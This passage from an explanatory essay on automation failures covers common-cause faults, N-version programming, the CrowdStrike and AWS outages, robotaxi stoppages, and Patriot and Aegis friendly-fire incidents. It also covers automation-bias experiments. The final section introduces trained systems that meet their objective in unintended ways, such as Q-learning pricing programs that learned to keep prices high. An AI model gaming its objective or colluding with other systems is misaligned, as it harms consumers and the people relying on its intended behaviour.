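After the failed repair, Knight's eight servers could no longer protect against one another's faults. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate parts or copies fail together. Such failures are easy to underestimate because they can leave the average number of failures unchanged.

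Suppose a company runs fifty machines, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The machines might fail independently, or they might all contain the same flaw, which some condition triggers in all fifty on one day in a thousand. Either way, the average number of failures a day is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05.

| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.05 | 0.05 |
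| Chance that at least one machine fails | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | about 2 in a billion | 0.1% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The last figure for independent machines is 0.001 to the 50th power, so small that the event will practically never happen. With a shared flaw, it happens about once every three years.

A manager can't reliably tell from experience which of these companies they are running. Among the independent machines, one fails about every three weeks, which is a nuisance but keeps the repair staff in practice. The machines with the shared flaw typically run for years without trouble before all stopping at once, so a manager who judged by the first year would probably prefer the flawed machines.

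Real machines fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose each of fifty machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and 1 per cent of that chance comes from a shared flaw while the rest is independent. All fifty will then fail together about once in 100,000 days. That is a hundred times rarer than if the whole risk were shared, but far more likely than the 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ for fully independent machines. Nearly all the risk of losing every machine at once comes from what they have in common, even if that is very little, so making each one more reliable in other respects barely reduces it. This holds for servers, cars or a fleet of weapons running the same software.

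### Backups written by different people

An obvious remedy is to make the copies different. In N-version programming, several teams write their own program from the same specification, all the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If three versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million:

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

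The whole benefit comes from squaring the small number, which is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (John Knight was a computer scientist with no connection to the broker.) They asked students at two universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

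They then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the same individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

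How well one version could back up another depended heavily on the pair. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million tests, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all 323 of them. Version 20 failed only 936 times in total, so if the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Pairing these two would have given an engineer almost no backup. Versions 3 and 24 failed 2,297 and 260 times, but never on the same test, so they would have made an excellent pair. Nobody had a way to tell these pairs apart before the million tests.

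Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions, and they judged that none came from errors in the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

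The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson pointed out themselves. It covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced programmer's version also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson counted a test as a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and most of those results were intermediate steps. Two versions could therefore fail the same test with different wrong answers, and a system that compared them would at least detect an error. Proponents of the method attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. They had originally concluded that several versions may well be more reliable than one, but that engineers cannot calculate how much more by multiplying the failure rates.

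It is hard to measure whether two versions of a program fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in 100,000 runs, they should fail together once in ten billion runs, and checking that rate would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

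Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If students at two universities made the same mistakes, versions from a single model may well do so too, and anyone relying on them as backups would need to test for shared mistakes.

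### Two failures in shared software

The security company CrowdStrike had several checks before its update of 19 July 2024, but the most important one contained the same error as the thing it was checking. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed customers' machines.

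In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of file for its Falcon software. The file's definition listed 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did not matter for the first few months, because the test files and the first real ones all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. One of the new entries sent out on 19 July had a specific pattern in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

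A program called the Content Validator had approved the file, but it used the same mistaken definition and so expected 21 values. A second check adds little if it relies on the same assumption as the first, which is another form of the problem Knight and Leveson found.

CrowdStrike also had not released the file to a small group of machines first. It has since introduced staged releases, which would probably have caught this fault, because a computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon the relevant kind of notification. But a staged release catches a fault only if the fault is triggered before the next stage. Knight Capital had installed its new code in stages over several days and did not discover the fault, because the orders that triggered Power Peg did not arrive until 1 August.

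The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 began when redundant programs interfered with each other. AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. One AWS program writes plans for which addresses DNS should list, and three others, called Enactors, carry out the plans. Only one Enactor is needed at any time, but AWS runs three, in separate locations, so that the work continues if one breaks down.

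AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong between two of them late on 19 October, Pacific time:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its plan over the newer one. Its check was by now out of date.
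4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was old, although it was now the one in use.

At 11:48 p.m. the directory entry for DynamoDB in that region became empty, and the automation could not repair it. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Neither Enactor broke down, and a single Enactor could not have caused the problem. The failure illustrates Perrow's argument that safeguards can create new kinds of accident, and it is the closest to a pure system accident of the cases here. Still, AWS called it a latent defect in the software, and programmers can fix it in a fairly ordinary way, by making an Enactor check its plan again just before using it.

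Engineers restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registrations with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers had to register again that their requests expired before the system could finish them, and the repeat attempts made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check began testing new servers before their network connections were ready, and it took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off part of the automation. The original fault accounted for about two and a half of the fourteen and a half hours, and the rest came from the recovery, when thousands of servers that normally register at different times all had to register at once.

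### Driverless cars that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo later told the California regulator that 829 of its vehicles had spent some time in the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated burst of these requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

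A remote centre that copes on normal days can fail when a shared fault leaves many cars needing help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 829 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About eight will need it at any moment, and twenty staff will almost always be enough. If a power cut leaves one car in ten needing help at once, the same twenty staff will have about 83 requests.

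Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Like the cars, the people who had to clear the streets had trouble getting a response from Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if the company treats each car as a separate case.

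Waymo's director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a power cut, so cars don't have to send a request at each junction where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means that a mistaken instruction could reach every car at once.

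A single fault shared by many machines may have caused the robotaxi outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped, some in the middle lanes of fast elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

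There are two accounts of the cause, both second-hand. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop so that they could collect data. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers and that each had then stopped where it was, following its rule for minimising risk. Baidu had still not published a cause when it resumed limited service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

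On either account, one event reached all the cars through a link they shared, and the cars may have worked as Baidu intended. Stopping can be reasonable for one car whose software can't resolve a situation, as pausing was for one trading firm in the Flash Crash, but a hundred cars stopping together can block a city's main roads. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car that loses contact to handle the situation with its own systems. That would help if the second account is right, but it would do little about a stop command that every car received and correctly carried out.

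## Operators who misread the machine: airliners and air defence

Waymo's remote staff and Knight Capital's technicians both had to step in when automation met a situation it could not handle. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this job is so hard and why more reliable automation can make it harder. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

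Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operators are left with the other tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong. Both are harder when the operators no longer do the rest of the job.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Somebody who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive a quarter or half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but a person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. People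 take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, yet they are out of practice.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A more basic difficulty is that a computer may decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the designers may have installed the computer because they did not trust human judgement. Bainbridge called the person's job "an impossible task".

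She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies. It concerns the failures that remain once automation has removed the easier ones, and it does not show that automation causes more accidents overall. One study she cites found that people did better by hand when controlling a single thing, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator.

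### Air France 447

Researchers have since named some of the mistakes people make with automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that it can persist even when people have contradictory information in front of them. An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operators did not expect because they misunderstood what it was doing. A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one setting of a machine while the machine is in another. Mode errors often cause automation surprises, since a person who is wrong about the setting will also be wrong about what happens next.

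On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law", in which computers keep the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. Pulling back is much less dangerous in normal law, so he may have made a mode error by relying on protections he no longer had, but nobody knows whether he did.

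The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the very low speed readings as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA found that the two pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot normally did the flying at that height and the pilots had to take over only when it had become unusually difficult.

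### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Unlike an airliner's crew, who can feel the aircraft move and look for the horizon, the crew of a Patriot battery see only symbols on a screen. Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the system's automation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

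Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, which makes the system semi-autonomous in the terms used here. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so the crew only supervise. The launchers have a separate setting, which allows them to fire on "ready" but not on "standby".

An engineer working for the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where Hawley considers that much automation reasonable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace that may be full of friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic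 missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step. The war gave the Army great confidence in the system, and it then assigned less experienced people to the crews and trained them less. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people he spoke to.

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. It still shot down two allied aircraft after misidentifying each as a missile.

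The main protection against such mistakes is identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right code. An aircraft that does not answer may be hostile, or its transponder may be broken.

### The British Tornado

At 23:48 UTC on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The local time was 02:48 on 23 March, so some accounts give the later date. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

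Patriot's computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They queried it, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

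Several safeguards had already failed by then. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The battery should also have been able to use Mode 1, an unencrypted form, but it lacked the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes might not have helped, though, if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

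It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person decided to fire. Hawley writes that commanders later changed their procedures so that batteries could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that automatic was the usual setting. The British summary also describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) reworded this as "autonomous mode".

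The two governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder along with Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and crew training, and the planning of aircraft routes. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more convincing, because some aircraft in a war will have broken transponders, and an air defence system that treats them as missiles is itself flawed.

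### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In the second incident, a US F-16 fighter attacked a Patriot radar. The Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board's only sentence on the case says the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy one. Neither account explains how Patriot's computer classified the F-16, which mode the battery was in or what its crew saw. Whoever decided to fire was right that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but mistook whose it was. IFF did not help, because it lets a battery query an aircraft but not the reverse.

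After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode without firing, and people would have time to check again before anyone switched the launchers to ready. This precaution helped cause the third incident, on 2 April.

By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, wanted to be prepared to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile was of a new type that steers itself into its target at the end of its flight. It searched for a ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead,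 killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

If this is right, the tactical director made a classic mode error. With the batteries in semi-automatic mode, his order would only have prepared the launchers. He either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The standby rule also illustrates Perrow's point about safeguards. It gave people a pause, but it also meant that an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

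The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gave a different account in 2019. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the Center's finding that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be automation bias rather than a mode error. The two accounts also imply different remedies. A requirement for human approval could have saved the aircraft if the battery fired automatically, but if an operator approved the shot, that requirement was already in place and did not work.

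Accounts of who was at fault also differ. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked press report, says that two batteries misidentified the jet and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because the director could still have aborted the missile in flight. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true, since Central Command could have rejected the board's recommendation. Hawley's account of the launch is more detailed, and he led the Army's later study of the accidents. But he had been warning about automatic mode since 1992, so he had a stake in that explanation.

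Sources also differ slightly on the date. The user-edited Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in UTC. After the accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so this largely ended Patriot's role in the war, though no more ballistic missiles came.

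### Two error rates

Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of them:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 1 in 20,500

There were also about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have misclassified each of the 41,000 flights, there would have been 2.46 million opportunities for a mistake, and two mistakes would be a rate of about one in 1.2 million. The 2.46 million figure is an upper limit because no battery could see every flight, though the Board also put the number of possible observations in the millions.

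Eighteen per cent is the share of Patriot's shots that hit friendly aircraft, and one in 20,500 is the share of friendly flights that Patriot shot down. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even if Patriot had hit all nine missiles and made only one mistake in 41,000 flights, one shot in ten would have hit a friendly aircraft.

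The fraction would matter to a pilot deciding whether to fly that night, but a crew deciding whether to believe the symbol on their screen need something closer to the percentage, which gave them good reason for doubt. The percentage is only a rough estimate, because two mistakes in 11 shots would be compatible with any underlying rate between about 2 and 52 per cent, if the shots were independent.

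The Board blamed the mismatch between Patriot's design and this war. The largely automatic procedures and the training to trust the software would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced only nine missiles in a month. The Board recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that IFF's Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

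The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley welcomes this but reports that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule would not necessarily have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the computer had classified both as missiles.

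Allied defences have hit friendly aircraft since then. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes the loss of three F-15s. At the time of publication, it was still unclear whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

### Correct data misread: USS Vincennes

Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a computer that was wrong, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread data that was largely correct. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system linked its radar, computers and missiles. A naval expert told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

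The Navy's 1988 investigation compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded, which showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to query the area around the airport the airliner had just left, where military aircraft were also based. After that report the crew expected an F-14, and some called out that the aircraft was descending. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led people to interpret what they saw as the attack they feared.

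The crew would have done better to trust the machine's altitude readings, so automation bias does not explain this mistake. The ship's display may have contributed, because it showed altitude as a number and operators had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. But better classification software would not have helped if people misremembered its output.

### Missing data taken for complete data: USS Gettysburg

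On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The ship carried a later version of Aegis and was responsible for air defence in the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from it.

Aircraft from the Truman had bombed targets in Yemen that evening. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, launched drones and missiles at the ships sooner than the crews expected, and commanders redirected some of the returning aircraft to help shoot them down. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours. By the time the last jets came back to the carrier, people on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had landed. Two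 Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg fired its first missile at 23:25 UTC and another about a minute later. The two airmen in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice that something was wrong, when friendly symbols appeared on what the crew had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

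Extracts from the investigation in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* show that much of the equipment was not working properly. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, and sometimes showed out-of-date information. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working, and the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were sound.

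This is a less obvious kind of automation bias. The crew relied on the absence of a signal, but a friendly aircraft whose reply was not getting through looked the same as an enemy that sent none. The Tornado was lost because of the same ambiguity, although its fault was in the aircraft and the Gettysburg's faults were largely in the ship.

The investigators put most of the blame on people. They concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Task & Purpose quotes them as calling the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", while TWZ's quotation has "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The Navy had relieved the captain of command in January 2025. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45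 days with the rest of the group, so its crew had little practice working with the Truman's aircraft.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to poor training opportunities, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion. It does not mention the faulty equipment, but Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The published accounts also differ slightly on dates. The press release dates the incident to 22 December, local time. Air Force Times reports that the Truman entered the Red Sea ten days before the incident, while TWZ reports that it entered seven days before.

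| | What the equipment indicated | What the crew believed | How the missile came to be fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado, 2003** | Anti-radiation missile | The same | The crew launched it, in the British account |
| **F/A-18, 2003** | Ballistic missile that did not exist | The same | Automatically after a "ready" order (Hawley), or with an operator's approval (Center for Naval Analyses) |
| **Vincennes, 1988** | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Descending F-14 | The captain decided |
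| **Gettysburg, 2024** | "Unknown" aircraft, with IFF faulty | Cruise missiles | The captain decided |

In at least two of these cases, and possibly all four, a person decided to fire. Governments often propose human approval as the safeguard for automated weapons, but it adds little when the person has only the machine's evidence, or has no time to consult anything else. Hawley goes further and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Gettysburg is a partial exception, because investigators thought the evidence was available but nobody put it together.

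### Experiments on trust in automation

Accidents show that automation bias can kill people but not how common it is, since nobody investigates the occasions when a crew rightly overrules a computer. Experiments can measure it by deliberately giving people bad advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer occasionally failed to prompt them, these students noticed 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it.

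Missing something because the machine gave no prompt is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction from it is an error of commission. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and that two-person crews did no better than individuals. On this evidence, a lecture about trusting Patriot too much might make its crew question a false missile report, but would not help the people on the Gettysburg notice that an IFF reply was missing.

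Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave some of them a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The sample is large and varied, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of an approaching missile or a commander expecting them to fire.

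People with some training can still be misled by automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent. The doctors could ignore the advice, so the gap suggests that many did not catch the errors. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it, and it does not compare flawed advice with no advice.

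Interface design can reduce the bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Extra checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid lowered performance because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

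A battery crew could in principle work the same way, by classifying a track from its speed, height and route before the computer displayed its classification. The Tornado's height and route matched the published procedure for returning to its base, so this check might have saved it. But the check would have taken up part of the minute the crew had, and they would have needed that time to fire if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

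## What changes when a system is trained rather than programmed

The British board of inquiry blamed the loss of the Tornado partly on Patriot's written criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, points out in a 2026 policy paper that Patriot and Aegis run on IF-THEN rules of this sort. Engineers can therefore trace an output back to the rule that produced it. A trained system has no written rule of this kind to trace an output back to.

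To train a classifier, engineers start with a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, often millions. They give it examples, such as radar tracks labelled "aircraft" or "missile", and define an objective, which is a score for how well its answers match the labels. A procedure then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the score. People choose the model's structure, the examples and the objective, but nobody writes down how to tell an aircraft from a missile. That method exists only in the final numbers, and there is no complete description of it in words.

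Suppose such a classifier mislabels an aircraft and an engineer wants to know why. She can repeat the calculation and will normally get the same answer. (ARI calls trained systems non-deterministic, but it also warns that enemies could craft misleading inputs, which relies on the systems' outputs being repeatable.) But she can't point to the number that means "no IFF reply" or fix the mistake by editing one line. She will probably have to add examples and retrain the model, which may change its other answers too.

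This difference matters more to engineers than to operators during an accident. Knight Capital's staff could not find the fault in time even though all the rules were written down.

Trained systems can surprise people in three ways. A system may fail on inputs unlike its training data, it may achieve its stated objective in a way nobody wanted, or several systems may do something together that none would do alone. Researchers have produced all three with programs that set prices.

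### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two programs set prices for competing firms. The firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and each program chose one of 15 prices every period. The competitive price was about 1.47, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its price alone if they competed only once. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.9.

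The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Each program remembered both prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each, the table had 3,375 entries. After every period, a program updated the one entry it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

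Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight given to future profits (0.95). Suppose an entry was 5.0, the price earned a profit of 0.3, and the best entry in the next situation was 5.2. The new value would be 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2) ≈ 5.04, so that price would rank slightly higher the next time the situation arose.

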